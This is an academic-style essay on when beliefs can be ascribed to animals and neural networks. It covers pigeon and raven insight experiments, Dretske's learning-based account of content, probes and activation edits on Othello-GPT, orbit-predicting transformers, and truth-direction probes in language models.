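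Epstein and colleagues call this a "sustained and natural conversation", and then explain it without mental terms. Jack pecked WHAT COLOR? because doing so had reliably produced a letter, and once a letter was lit, pecking THANK YOU and then the matching colour had brought him food. They add that a similar account would cover the chimpanzees and comparable human language, but this weakens their case against mental terms. Children also learn to ask for things partly by getting them, and we still say that they ask. So a history of reward cannot by itself show that Jack was not asking. The fact that he had only one rigid sequence is a better reason for doubt.

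In a follow-up that Epstein describes, the researchers taught each bird both roles and then removed the partition between the two panels. A bird would look at the hidden colour, peck the matching letter although it didn't have to, cross the chamber, look back at the lit letter and then peck the colour, as if using the letter as a reminder. The birds stopped pecking the letters when the researchers took the curtain away, and started again when the curtain returned. This behaviour is closer to the flexible use of information that Starzak and Newen require for belief.

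The next feat was self-recognition. Gordon Gallup had reported that chimpanzees used a mirror to find marks on their own faces, and he credited them with a self-concept. Epstein, Lanza and Skinner trained pigeons for 10 to 15 hours, rewarding them for pecking blue dots stuck to parts of their bodies that they could see. Separately, they rewarded the birds for facing a mirror and then turning to peck the spot on the wall where a blue dot had just flashed. In the test, each bird had a dot on its breast and wore a bib that hid the dot whenever it bent its head. None of the three birds pecked at the dot while the mirror was covered, but within seconds of it being uncovered they began to move their heads down towards the part of the bib that hid the dot.

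Epstein suggested that "self-concept" is a bad scientific category that had held up the search for the real causes of the behaviour, rather than concluding that pigeons have a self-concept too. A year later, in *The Self-Concept and Other Daemons* (1982), he argued that the term at best describes the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Gallup objected that his chimpanzees had explored their bodies in the mirror before anyone marked them (Nautilus, *When Does a Consciousness Test Not Test for Consciousness?*, 2014). Several teams failed to reproduce the pigeon result, though the psychologists Uchino and Watanabe eventually succeeded.

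Gallup's objection shows that the chimpanzees did something the pigeons did not. But finding the mark still doesn't show that an animal has a self-concept, because the pigeons found it using two much simpler skills. Even for chimpanzees, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* (2021), researchers dispute whether passing the test shows awareness of one's own mind or only of one's body.

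The last study, *'Insight' in the pigeon* (Epstein, Kirshnit and colleagues, 1984), was published without Skinner and varied the birds' training. It used a problem that Wolfgang Köhler had set chimpanzees, who had to move a box under a hanging banana and climb on it. Birds given the full training learned to push a box towards a green spot, to climb onto a fixed box and peck a toy banana above it, and to stop jumping and flying at a banana out of reach. In the test, the banana hung out of reach, the box stood away from it, and there was no green spot.

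| What the birds had learned | Birds | What they did in the test |
|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 4 | All solved it, one only after 24 minutes, most of them under harsh lighting |
| To peck the banana, but not to climb | 2 | Stretched towards it, then gave up |
| To climb and peck, but not to push | 2 | Never pushed the box |
| To climb and peck, and to push the box aimlessly | 2 | Pushed it all over the floor; one solved the problem after more than 14 minutes |
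| To push towards the spot, climb and peck, but not to stop jumping | 1 | Jumped and flew for several minutes, then solved it after about 7 |

The first three birds with full training looked back and forth between the banana and the box, then suddenly pushed the box towards the banana, stopped beneath it, climbed onto the box and pecked the banana. The researchers had never rewarded them for pushing the box towards the banana, and had trained them not to push it when the banana was present. The performance was new, but whether a bird managed it depended on which of its components the bird had learned.

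Epstein and colleagues explain most of the steps by ordinary conditioning. They say the birds looked "confused" because two habits were competing, and climbed because a box under a banana was a familiar signal to climb. They do not know why the birds pushed the box towards the banana. They suggest that the banana had become important to the birds through its link with food, since birds that had never learned to peck it did not push the box towards it until they had. We would expect the same if the birds pushed the box because they wanted to reach the banana. The training history rules out insight without relevant experience, but the birds may still have learned some facts about boxes and bananas and put them together.

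The pigeons were standing in for people, but Epstein conceded that a learning history that produces human-like behaviour in a pigeon may not be what produces it in people.

### Ravens without training

Bernd Heinrich, whose report of ravens robbing an osprey Kornblith relied on, used a known learning history for the opposite purpose. In *An Experimental Investigation of Insight in Common Ravens (Corvus corax)* (1995), he tested five ravens he had raised from nestlings. He hung dried meat from a perch on 70 centimetres of string. To get it, a raven had to reach down, pull up a loop of string, step on the loop, let go with its bill, and repeat this at least five times. Heinrich put the strings out only while he was watching, so that no bird could practise unseen.

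One raven yanked at the string on the first day, lost interest, and six hours later performed the whole sequence and got the meat. From then on it succeeded every time. A second raven managed it on the sixth day and two more later in the month, while the fifth never did. Canaries and greenfinches had learned the task only when an experimenter put the food on the perch and gradually lengthened the string. Heinrich's successful ravens also seemed to grasp that the meat was tied on. When he shooed them away, they never tried to fly off with it. Two crows did try when he gave them tied meat, and they learned not to after five and nine attempts.

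If someone had trained the ravens by stages, the training would have explained the sequence, and there would have been little reason to think that they had worked it out. Heinrich could exclude that explanation because he knew the birds' history. He also thought an inborn routine unlikely, since in twelve years he had never seen a raven pull on one thing to get another. He did not claim proof, and allowed that a raven might have stepped on the string by chance and only then seen what this achieved. When he crossed a string holding meat with one holding a rock, only one raven usually chose correctly, and three others never did in 79 trials.

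In *Testing problem solving in ravens*, Heinrich and Bugnyar (2005) repeated the experiment with controls for fear of the string, competition and copying. Five of six ravens suddenly produced the whole sequence. The same five could also raise the meat by pulling a string down, but ravens with no experience of pulling up meat could not.

Later work on crows suggested a rival explanation that Heinrich had not excluded. Each time a bird pulls the string and steps on it, the meat comes closer and stays closer, and seeing this may reward the bird for the action. The bird could then learn the sequence within seconds, without first imagining the outcome. In *An Investigation into the Cognition Behind Spontaneous String Pulling*, Taylor, Medina and colleagues (2010) tested this idea by hanging the string through a small hole in a board. New Caledonian crows could then see the meat only from directly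 above, which made it hard to tell whether it was getting closer.

Four crows that had already mastered ordinary string-pulling did much worse with the board. The share of pulls they followed with a step fell from 96% to 56%. Of four crows that had never pulled up food, one solved the problem, and it improved only gradually. Of another four given a mirror that showed the meat from the side, two solved it about as efficiently as the experienced birds. If the crows had worked out in advance what pulling and stepping would do, losing sight of the meat should have mattered much less. Taylor and colleagues also point out that ravens pulling a string down would have had to look up at the string and down at the meat, which might be why the inexperienced ones failed. Because each group had only four birds, they do not regard their results as conclusive, but they have shown that an animal can learn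 without being trained.

The word "insight" is part of the trouble. Shupe (2024), in *The irreconcilability of insight*, observes that psychologists usually identify insight in people by a reported "aha" experience and in animals by ruling out associative learning, so they may be studying different things in people and animals. Shupe recommends asking about means-end reasoning instead, which is also the better question for anyone interested in belief. The feedback explanation still credits the bird with seeing where the meat is and wanting it, but not with believing, before the first pull, that pulling and stepping will bring the meat up.

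### Learning as the source of a belief

Epstein and Heinrich both treated learning as a rival to mental explanation. Fred Dretske, who denied that magnetic bacteria have full beliefs partly because they cannot learn by association, thought that beliefs can explain behaviour only because of learning. His argument distinguishes two kinds of cause. In *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, Dretske (2004) illustrates them with a computer. Moving the mouse is the triggering cause of the cursor's movement. The hardware and programming are the structuring cause, because they are why moving the mouse has that effect.

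Suppose a rat gets food for pressing a bar, but only while a light is on. Some state of its brain occurs when the light is on and so indicates the light, much as smoke indicates fire. Before training, that state has no effect on pressing. Because pressing brings food only when the light is on, training links the state to pressing because of what the state indicates. In Dretske's terms, learning has recruited the indicator to control a movement. The state now has the function of indicating the light, so it is wrong if a reflection triggers it, just as the frog's state about flies is wrong when a bee triggers it.

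On this view, Jill's history of reward is compatible with her believing that the light is green. Through that history, a state that indicated green came to make her peck G because it indicated green, so what the state is about makes a difference to what she does. Dretske did not extend this account to instinct. If plovers inherit the broken-wing display, natural selection explains why plovers with that wiring exist, but what a particular plover's internal states indicate did not help to wire that plover.

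The history of Hans's rewards does not by itself settle what he had a state about. Rewards presumably linked his stopping to a state that occurred when the questioner's head went up, so the account sensibly implies that he had a state about a head movement and none about the number seven. But during his lessons the head usually went up when the count was right, so the state also indicated that the count was right. We can reply that it carried that information only by way of the head, but we know this only because Pfungst's tests revealed how the state worked.

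New behaviour is harder for Dretske to explain. Nobody had rewarded a pigeon for pushing a box towards a banana, so training had not recruited any state to produce that movement. He can say that earlier learning supplied states that combined to produce something new, but then much of the explanation lies in how they combined.

If a belief gets its content from learning, a creature with no past has no beliefs, however well it behaves. Donald Davidson imagined such a creature in 1987. Lightning destroys Davidson in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks home, greets Davidson's friends and writes philosophy. Davidson held that Swampman does not recognise the friends, because he has never met them, and that he has no thoughts at all. Dretske accepted that his own theory has the same consequence.

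Many philosophers think this refutes any such theory. Ascribing Davidson's beliefs to Swampman would predict everything he does, and an examination of his brain would find the same things as an examination of Davidson's. Dretske's side can reply that the sight of a friend's face led Davidson to say her name because he had learned whose face it was. In Swampman the same connection exists by accident, so "he says her name because he believes it is her" wrongly explains why the connection exists.

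The reply is right about that, but people who explain an action by a belief usually want to know what prompted the action and what the person would have done otherwise. Attributing a belief answers both questions as well for Swampman as for Davidson. Swampman would also start learning at once, so on Dretske's theory he would soon acquire beliefs about where the cups are kept, though nobody watching him reach for one could tell when this happened. It seems more plausible that he has beliefs from the start and that learning is how beliefs ordinarily come to guide action.

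An animal's or network's learning history can therefore bear on an ascription in different ways. The history of the pigeons at the mirror supplied a simpler explanation of their behavior than a self-concept. This counts against ascribing a self-concept to a chimpanzee only if the chimpanzee had a similar history and that history would have been enough to produce its behavior. The history of Heinrich's ravens ruled out training by stages, but it could not rule out learning that takes a few seconds. If Dretske is right about Jill, her history gives her internal state its content, so learning that rewards produced her pecking is no reason to deny that she believes the light is green.

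## Networks trained on Othello games and planetary orbits

Epstein decided what his pigeons learned in the laboratory, but they could already see, walk and peck when they arrived. A researcher who trains a small neural network from random starting weights can choose every example it learns from. If the network ends up holding information that was not stated in any example, researchers already know what it was trained on and can concentrate on what that information does.

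Researchers usually ask whether a network trained on Othello games or planetary orbits has a "world model". The working definition in *MetaOthello* (2026) is an internal representation from which one could reconstruct the hidden state of the process that produced the data. For records of a board game, the hidden state is the position on the board. Having a world model in this sense requires less than having beliefs, because the definition does not mention how the network uses the representation.

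### A network that never saw a board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc may change colour many times, so a list of who played where does not directly give the colour of the disc on any square.

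In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, the kind of network used in chatbots, only on lists of moves from Othello games. A program produced 20 million games by choosing legal moves at random, so there was no strategy to learn. The game starts with the four central squares filled, and the lists represented each of the other 60 squares with an arbitrary symbol. The data contained no description of the board, the two colours, or which squares are adjacent, such as B4 and C4. The network, called Othello-GPT, was trained only to predict the next move.

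On games it had not seen, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check that it had not just memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without the quarter of all possible games that open with the move C5. That copy's error rate on new games was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probes misclassified 1.7% of squares, while the same kind of probe misclassified 26.2% when trained on an untrained copy of the network. Since both copies received the same moves, the probe could not have been computing the board from the moves by itself; training the network had put the information into a form the probe could read.

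To find out whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues edited its activations. In one example, the probe read a white disc on E6. They adjusted the activations little by little until the probe read a black disc there instead, then let the network finish its computation. The network's predictions changed to the moves that would be legal with a black disc on E6. Because the layer after an edit partly restored the original disc, they repeated the edit at every layer from the middle of the network onwards.

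They did this for 1,000 positions and compared the network's top predictions for each with the moves that would be legal on the edited board, counting as errors the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it missed. The network averaged 2.68 errors per position without the edit and 0.12 with it. Another 1,000 edits produced boards that no legal game could reach, so the network could not have memorised which moves follow them. For these boards, the average fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06.

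These edits also show what ascribing an internal state adds. "It predicts legal moves" describes Othello-GPT's ordinary behaviour without mentioning a board inside it. But after an edit, the network predicts moves that are illegal in the actual game and legal on the board that the probe reads. Only someone who ascribes a representation of the board would have expected this. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reports that, in recent philosophical work, a representation must play a causal role in the system's behaviour, and the system must exploit it in a way that explains its success. Othello-GPT's states seem to meet both requirements.

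### Black and white, or mine and yours

Li and colleagues succeeded only with fairly complex probes. A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, was wrong about at least 20% of squares, so they concluded that the network represented the board in a nonlinear form.

A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found a simpler explanation in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They used linear probes to classify discs as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or white. These probes reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% at best for linear probes for black and white.

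Anyone who knows whose turn it is can work out a disc's colour from whether it is "mine" or "yours", and vice versa. A black disc on D3 is "mine" when black is to move and "yours" when white is. To recover the disc's colour from Othello-GPT's activations, a probe must combine the owner with the turn, which a complex probe can do and a linear one cannot. When black is to move, the activations therefore carry both the information that D3 is black and the information that it belongs to the player about to move, so we cannot choose between these contents by asking which information is present.

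We can choose by finding out which one the network uses. The rules of Othello treat the colours alike, and a move's legality depends only on which discs belong to the player making it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu 2023) points out that the network has to predict black's moves and white's moves in turn, so a code relative to the player suits its task. Nanda and colleagues could change a disc's owner by adding a single direction, a fixed pattern of numbers, to the activations. This cut the errors from 2.723 per position to 0.10, about as well as the more elaborate edits had. They also found parts of the network that attended only to every other move, and so only to one player's moves.

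"Mine" is still a misleading word for what the network represents, because it suggests a player with a side. Othello-GPT predicts both players' moves and was not trained to win. "This disc belongs to whoever moves next" fits the evidence equally well and attributes less to the network.

Nanda and colleagues conclude that researchers risk projecting their own preconceptions onto a network, since black and white seemed the obvious categories to people. Friedman and Duede extend this worry to probes for truth, which might instead be detecting something like "widely believed by experts". The same mistake can also lead us to attribute too little to a network. Someone who had tried only linear probes for black and white might have concluded that Othello-GPT had no usable representation of the board, when the probes were testing for the wrong property.

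Othello-GPT's states seem best described as representing an abstract position, meaning which places line up and who holds them, rather than anything about physical discs or squares. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that a list of moves determines a position only given a convention that matches symbols to squares and a rule for updating the board. *MetaOthello* trains networks on several sets of rules, under which the same list of moves leads to different boards. Othello-GPT's states match Othello boards because its games followed Othello's rules, but a game with coins in 64 slots and the same pattern of lines would have produced exactly the same data.

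### One board or many local rules

Nanda and colleagues tested whether Othello-GPT updates a board after each move and then uses it to find the legal moves. They compared the earliest layer at which probes read the whole board correctly with the earliest layer at which the network predicted all the legal moves correctly. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves often came first, even when only the squares that made those moves legal had to be correct. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so a shortcut may be enough. But editing the board inside the network still changed its predictions in the second half of games, cutting errors from 1.988 to 0.112, so the network seems to use both shortcuts and its board representation.

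The network's representation of the board also seems to come largely from local rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one such rule, which earlier researchers found in a single neuron (one of the network's units). If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron shifts the representation towards B4, C4 and D4 belonging to that player. This is a good guess, since a move to A4 often traps discs along that row. But the rule does not check whose discs they were, and the move may have trapped discs along a diagonal instead, so other parts of the network must sometimes correct it.

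Singh and colleagues looked for such rules automatically. In layer 5, the sixth of the network's eight layers, short rules about the board accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activity of 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Many of these neurons respond to a pattern that makes a particular move legal, such as a diagonal of discs ending at an empty square. The network's predictions stayed accurate when the rules replaced the rule-like neurons, but became much worse when those neurons were removed.

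They also switched off only the neurons for one pattern that can make a move legal. For moves outside the central sixteen squares, this reduced the move's probability to less than a hundredth of its original value in 7.7% of positions where that pattern made the move legal, but in only 0.76% of positions where a different pattern did. The neurons therefore behave roughly as their rules describe, but other mechanisms must contribute, because the move usually kept much of its probability. Nobody has yet explained Othello-GPT as completely as researchers have explained some networks that do arithmetic.

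The local rules are better understood as an account of how the network builds and uses the board representation, though some researchers treat them as a rival to it. Singh and colleagues report that the first five layers mostly build up the state of the board, and that the rules for legal moves are concentrated in the next two. The neuron for A4 helps the network compute who holds D4, and a later neuron's response to a pattern depends on who holds D4. Finding these rules would not show that the network has no beliefs about the board, just as discovering how a person works out where her keys are would not show that she has no belief about where they are.

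But the local rules do count against the more ambitious claim that Othello-GPT understands the general rule that trapped discs change colour. Someone who understands this rule can apply it to any line on the board, whereas the neuron for A4 works for only one row, from one end. Beckmann and Queloz distinguish understanding the current state of the world from understanding the principle that unifies many facts, and Othello-GPT has a much better claim to the former. The edits to impossible boards don't show a grasp of the general rule, because a neuron that checks three squares in a line will respond to those squares even if the rest of the board could never occur.

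Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, looked for stronger evidence that models represent the board, without using probes. They trained seven language models on Othello, from GPT-2 to the much larger Qwen2.5. Trained on all the random games, every model gave an illegal move as its top prediction less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to predict two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. This is puzzling if the models track the board, because the second move should then be no harder than the first, and the error rate for two moves should stay below 0.2%.

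Yuan and Søgaard then searched for the best mapping from one model's activations to another's, and found similarities of 69% to 97%. They consider this better evidence than probing that the models represent the board, but it looks weaker because they compared the models with each other and not with the board. Two models could be similar because both record which squares the players have used. The models in this comparison had also trained on only 20,000 games. After that little training on random games, their top predictions were still illegal 24% to 38% of the time, so they probably didn't share an accurate representation of the board.

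### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked a similar question about physics, namely whether a network that learned to predict planets' orbits would also learn the force that explains them. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses and could predict their positions very well. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that pulls each planet towards the sun, and could use the same force to explain much else.

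Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and trained a transformer to predict where the planets would be next. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. For predictions one step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that each planet stays where it is.

They tested what the network had learned by examining its inductive bias, the kind of pattern a learner tends to assume when a few examples leave many patterns open. They made 100 small datasets of 100 examples each. In each dataset, a simple formula turned the state of a solar system (its masses and the planets' relative positions and velocities) into a number. They trained a separate copy of the network on each dataset and had it predict the numbers for other orbits. If the network relied on this Newtonian state, each copy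 should predict similar numbers for two orbits in similar states. But the copies often predicted different numbers for orbits in similar states, and similar numbers for orbits in very different states.

Vafa and colleagues also trained the network to predict forces directly. Newton's law says that the force between a planet and its sun is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. For our own solar system, they gave the network 1% of the true forces, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then trained it on forces from thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. In five samples of systems, the program found five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was the cosine of a cosine of one of the masses, and did not include distance at all. A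 simple method that received the true masses and positions led the program to the correct law every time.

The comparison with that method is not quite fair. A heavy planet and a light one follow almost the same path around a much heavier sun, so no network could have learned a planet's mass from the orbits it was trained on. Vafa and colleagues tried to make up for this by supplying two true forces from each system they tested. The network also failed a test on our own solar system, which is more convincing because they scaled the forces so that each planet's largest force was one, making its mass irrelevant.

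It is less clear what the failure shows about what the network has learned. Vafa and colleagues also gave three 2025 chatbots (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions at 450 times and the size of the force at ten of those times, without saying that the ten values were forces. Most of the chatbots' guesses for the other times were poor, although all three could have stated Newton's law if asked. So a system can have information about the law and still not apply it to a problem that requires it.

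Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Kepler to Newton*. They examined the network that Vafa and colleagues had released and found that it represented positions too imprecisely to compute a force that depends on distance from the sun. Its designers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol, so at first the network treated neighbouring places as unrelated. Training only partly corrected this. When Liu and colleagues used a linear probe to read positions from the network's symbols, a circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud of points.

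Liu and colleagues gave new networks ordinary coordinates and added noise to the inputs during training to keep errors from building up. They also varied how many past positions a network could use. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the size and shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly (accounting for 99.8% of the variation) but the forces less well (about 90%). With only two positions, the probes recovered the forces almost perfectly (99.9%) but the ellipse less well. Two positions are enough to apply Newton's law, but they give a network little data for fitting an ellipse.

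So a transformer can learn to encode Newton's forces, but only after researchers who knew the law had arranged for it. The networks with longer memories predicted orbits better, so selecting for accuracy alone would have favoured Kepler's account over Newton's. "Newtonian" also overstates the result, because all of Liu and colleagues' suns had the same mass, so the force depended only on the planet's position. Their evidence comes only from linear probes, which leaves open whether the networks use the forces.

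The reply does show that the original question assumed what the network would have to represent. Vafa and colleagues tested specifically for Newton's forces, as the first Othello probes had tested for black and white. A network that does not represent those forces may still represent the ellipse that a planet follows. Liu and colleagues call this mere curve-fitting, but planets do follow ellipses very closely, and Kepler believed that they did without knowing the cause.

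### The same test on Othello

Vafa and colleagues also applied their test to networks trained on Othello. They labelled each board 0 or 1 at random, trained a copy of the network on 100 labelled move lists, and repeated this with 100 different labellings. Different lists of moves can lead to the same board, so a network that relies on the board should give those lists the same label. It should also treat different boards differently. The two scores are

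- respecting the board: the chance that two lists get the same label, given that they lead to the same board;
- distinguishing boards: one minus the chance that two lists get the same label, given that they lead to different boards.

Vafa and colleagues rescaled both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. In a separate experiment, they trained networks to answer more natural questions about the board. The table compares a transformer that had first learned to predict Othello moves with one that started from random weights.

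| Test | Started from random weights | First trained on Othello moves |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting the board | 0.708 | 0.703 |
| Distinguishing boards | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Are there more black or white discs? | 75.4% correct | 95.6% correct |
| Does black have more discs in the top or bottom half? | 85.5% correct | 96.5% correct |
| Does black have more discs on the edges? | 96.7% correct | 99.6% correct |

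On the random labels, learning Othello did not help the transformer give the same predictions for the same board, and it made the transformer worse at distinguishing boards. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer does not use the board when it learns new tasks. But learning Othello helped a great deal on the natural questions, which is hard to explain unless the network had information about the discs that a new task could use. The results suggest that further training can use the board, but that the network does not rely on it when it has only a few examples.

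Vafa and colleagues found a clue to what the transformer relies on instead. It distinguished different boards less well when they allowed exactly the same next moves (0.458) than when their legal moves differed (0.625). At each step of training, the only difference between boards that affected the loss was which moves were legal, so we have reason to expect the network to track most reliably what matters for the next move. This training history does not undermine the claim that the network tracks the board, since tracking discs is a good way to find legal moves. If Dretske is right, training even gave these states the function of tracking discs.

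### From tracking the board to believing

Nanda and colleagues describe their edits as changing the network's "belief state of the board". Friedman and Duede set out four conditions, taken from Herrmann and Levinstein, for an internal state to count as a belief. The state should generally be accurate, cohere with the system's other states, guide what the system does, and be present across different domains.

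Othello-GPT's internal states are accurate and guide its predictions, but the evidence that they are coherent is mixed. When researchers changed how a single layer represented a disc, the next layer partly restored the original. Li and colleagues favour the explanation that later layers still received information from before the edit, which is simpler than supposing that the network noticed a mistake. Once the edits were thorough enough, the network's predictions fitted impossible boards as well as possible ones.

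Starzak and Newen require that a believer be able to represent several things as having the same property, and there is some evidence for this kind of structure in the network. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) notes that squares and colours are separate concepts, which unrelated probes would miss, and reports that the network's directions share structure. This would make "D3 is mine" and "E6 is mine" more like two thoughts with a common part.

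The last condition is the hardest to meet, because Othello-GPT does only one thing. Goldstein and Levinstein use it as a leading example of internal representation, but they also note that nearly every theory of belief requires dispositions to act. A desire to name legal moves would add nothing to an explanation that credits Othello-GPT with beliefs about which squares are occupied, because that desire would never vary. In this respect the network is like the plover, whose detection of a predator leads only to the broken-wing display. The network combines far more information than the plover needs to, but always for the same purpose.

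Li and colleagues trained another network on about 140,000 games between experts. Editing its representation of many squares that didn't affect legality also changed the probability of its top move. So a network can use its representation of the board for more than legality if doing so helps it predict the moves in its training data. But this was a separate network with its own single task. The case for belief would be stronger if one network, without further training, used the same states to play to win, to play to lose and to say who was ahead. If editing its state for D3 changed all three in the appropriate way, "it believes that D3 is black's" would explain something that "its state for D3 controls its predictions" does not.

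Until someone shows this, the Othello experiments support attributing to the network a state that tracks the board position and that the network uses, but they leave open whether that state is a belief. An interpretationist might already be content to call it one, because describing what the network takes the board to be predicts its moves, even after the state is edited. A representationalist should want evidence that the state plays more roles. If such states were beliefs, they would be reliable enough to give the network a good claim to knowledge on Kornblith's account, at least for random games like those it trained on, since the process that produces them gets more than 99% of squares right.

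The orbit experiments support weaker claims about what a network represents than the Othello experiments do. The network of Vafa and colleagues predicted positions extremely well, but no one has shown that it has an internal state that accurately represents forces, or even distances. Its predictions therefore don't justify saying that it believes Newton's law, though it may still represent something about orbits despite its failure with forces. The networks that Liu and colleagues trained do contain information about ellipses or forces. Researchers could now edit the encoded ellipse in one of them, as Li and colleagues edited an encoded disc, and check whether the predicted positions follow the new path.

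## Truth directions inside language models

Othello-GPT's states concern one board and serve one task, but a language model handles statements about many subjects, including cities, sums, medicines and people. Researchers can therefore look inside it for a signal that marks a statement as true whatever its subject. They call this signal a truth direction, meaning a fixed direction in the model's activations that separates true statements from false ones. If a model has a truth direction and relies on it, then "the model believes that Paris is in France" describes an internal state that helps to produce the model's output about Paris.

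### Building a truth probe

Researchers build a truth probe much as they would build one for grammatical number, but they train it on simple statements that they have labelled true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France". They usually take one layer's activations for the final full stop, because by then the model has processed the whole sentence. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use a standard formula for a linear probe's estimate of the probability that a statement is true:

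p = σ(w · h), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here h is the list of activations for the statement, minus the average over all training statements. The truth direction is w, a list of weights of the same length, learned in training. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives the statement's score, w · h, which σ converts into a number between 0 and 1.

The model that Poulis and colleagues mainly study has 4,096 activations at each layer. Suppose that a layer had only two, and that four training statements produced these values:

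| Statement | Label | Activations | Score with w = (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | (1, 3) | 7 |
| Cairo is in Egypt | true | (3, 5) | 13 |
| Paris is in Egypt | false | (−1, −3) | −7 |
| Cairo is in France | false | (−3, −5) | −13 |

A simple way to find a direction is to subtract the average activations for the false statements from the average for the true ones. The true average is (2, 4) and the false average is (−2, −4), so the difference is (4, 8), which points the same way as (1, 2). Suppose a new statement, "Lima is in Peru", produces the activations (1, 1). Using only these two activations, the probe computes a score of 1 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 3 and classifies the statement as true, with p = 0.95.

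### Early probes and the word "not"

In their influential 2023 paper *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained small neural networks as truth probes on statements about several topics, such as animals and companies. They then tested the probes on a topic left out of the training. The probes did well, which suggested that they had detected something more general than facts about the training topics.

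But the statements did not include negations such as "Penguins cannot fly". Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) report in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that when they added some, the accuracy of this kind of probe on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. It fell this far even after they had trained the probes on other negated statements.

The two-number layer shows how this can happen. Suppose the true statement "Paris is not in Egypt" produces (2, −4), and the false statement "Paris is not in France" produces (−2, 4). Their scores are −6 and 6, so the probe gets both wrong. The first activation in this layer is positive whenever the statement is true. The second is positive whenever the city is in the country, whether or not the sentence contains "not". Both activations separated the true training statements from the false ones, and the probe put more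 weight on the second because it differed more between the two groups.

Collin Burns and colleagues had tried to find a truth direction without any labels. They paired each statement, x⁺, with its negation, x⁻, and relied on the fact that exactly one of the two is true. For each pair, they trained the probe to minimise

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for anyone with consistent beliefs. The second term penalises a probe that satisfies the first by assigning 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, whereas 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The second term also pushes the probe's outputs towards 0 and 1 however unsure the model is, so they can't be used to measure the model's confidence.

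This method often reached accuracies above 80% in Burns and colleagues' own tests. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried it on plain statements and their negations, the probes achieved a low loss but only 50% to 57% accuracy. The probes had found some property other than truth that a statement and its negation do not share. Many properties fit that description. For example, "most Westerners believe this" is usually true of either a statement or its negation, but not both.

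### Four criteria for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein drew on these failures and on philosophical theories of belief to develop the four criteria that Othello-GPT met only in part. They think that the more fully an internal state meets each criterion, the more useful it is to call that state a belief.

Accuracy requires that the state be mostly right on matters where we would expect the model to have true beliefs. We ascribe beliefs to a model partly to explain why it succeeds so often, and states unconnected with the truth would not explain that. The label-free probes fail this requirement because what they found was consistent but hardly more accurate than chance.

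Azaria and Mitchell's probes were accurate on the original statements, but their verdicts were not coherent. If a model believes that Paris is in France, it should disbelieve that Paris is not in France. It should also give the same verdict on "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". Without this coherence, we could not say what the model believes, because the answer would depend on our choice of words. Researchers can test coherence even where nobody knows the truth, for example by checking that a model does not believe the number of stars in the Milky Way is both even and odd.

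Uniformity requires the same method of reading beliefs to work on cities, numbers and every other subject. This requirement is mostly practical, since we want to find out what a model believes about questions we can't answer ourselves. A model might track the truth in different ways for different subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that such a model would have beliefs in some sense, but it would have no single state for a probe to find.

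Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark's probes succeed at this in some tests and fail in others. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares them with a classifier that uses only the wording of the statements. When researchers trained on statements that one number is larger than another and tested on statements that one is smaller, the wording classifier got everything wrong, as we would expect if swapping the two words reverses the right answer. The probes got 7% right in a model with 13 billion weights, close to what the wording alone would predict, and 55% in one with 70 billion. But when researchers trained on both kinds of comparison and tested on translations from Spanish, the wording classifier got 49% right and the probes got 97% in both models, a result that no pattern of words could have produced.

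The last criterion, use, requires the model to rely on the state in producing its output, because beliefs guide what a believer does. Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether a statement was true, shifted its activations from the true side to the false side, and checked whether its answer changed. Herrmann and Levinstein want to see wider effects. They imagine a model that advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella. If researchers pushed its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and the model then recommended a newspaper instead, that state would be functioning partly as a belief does.

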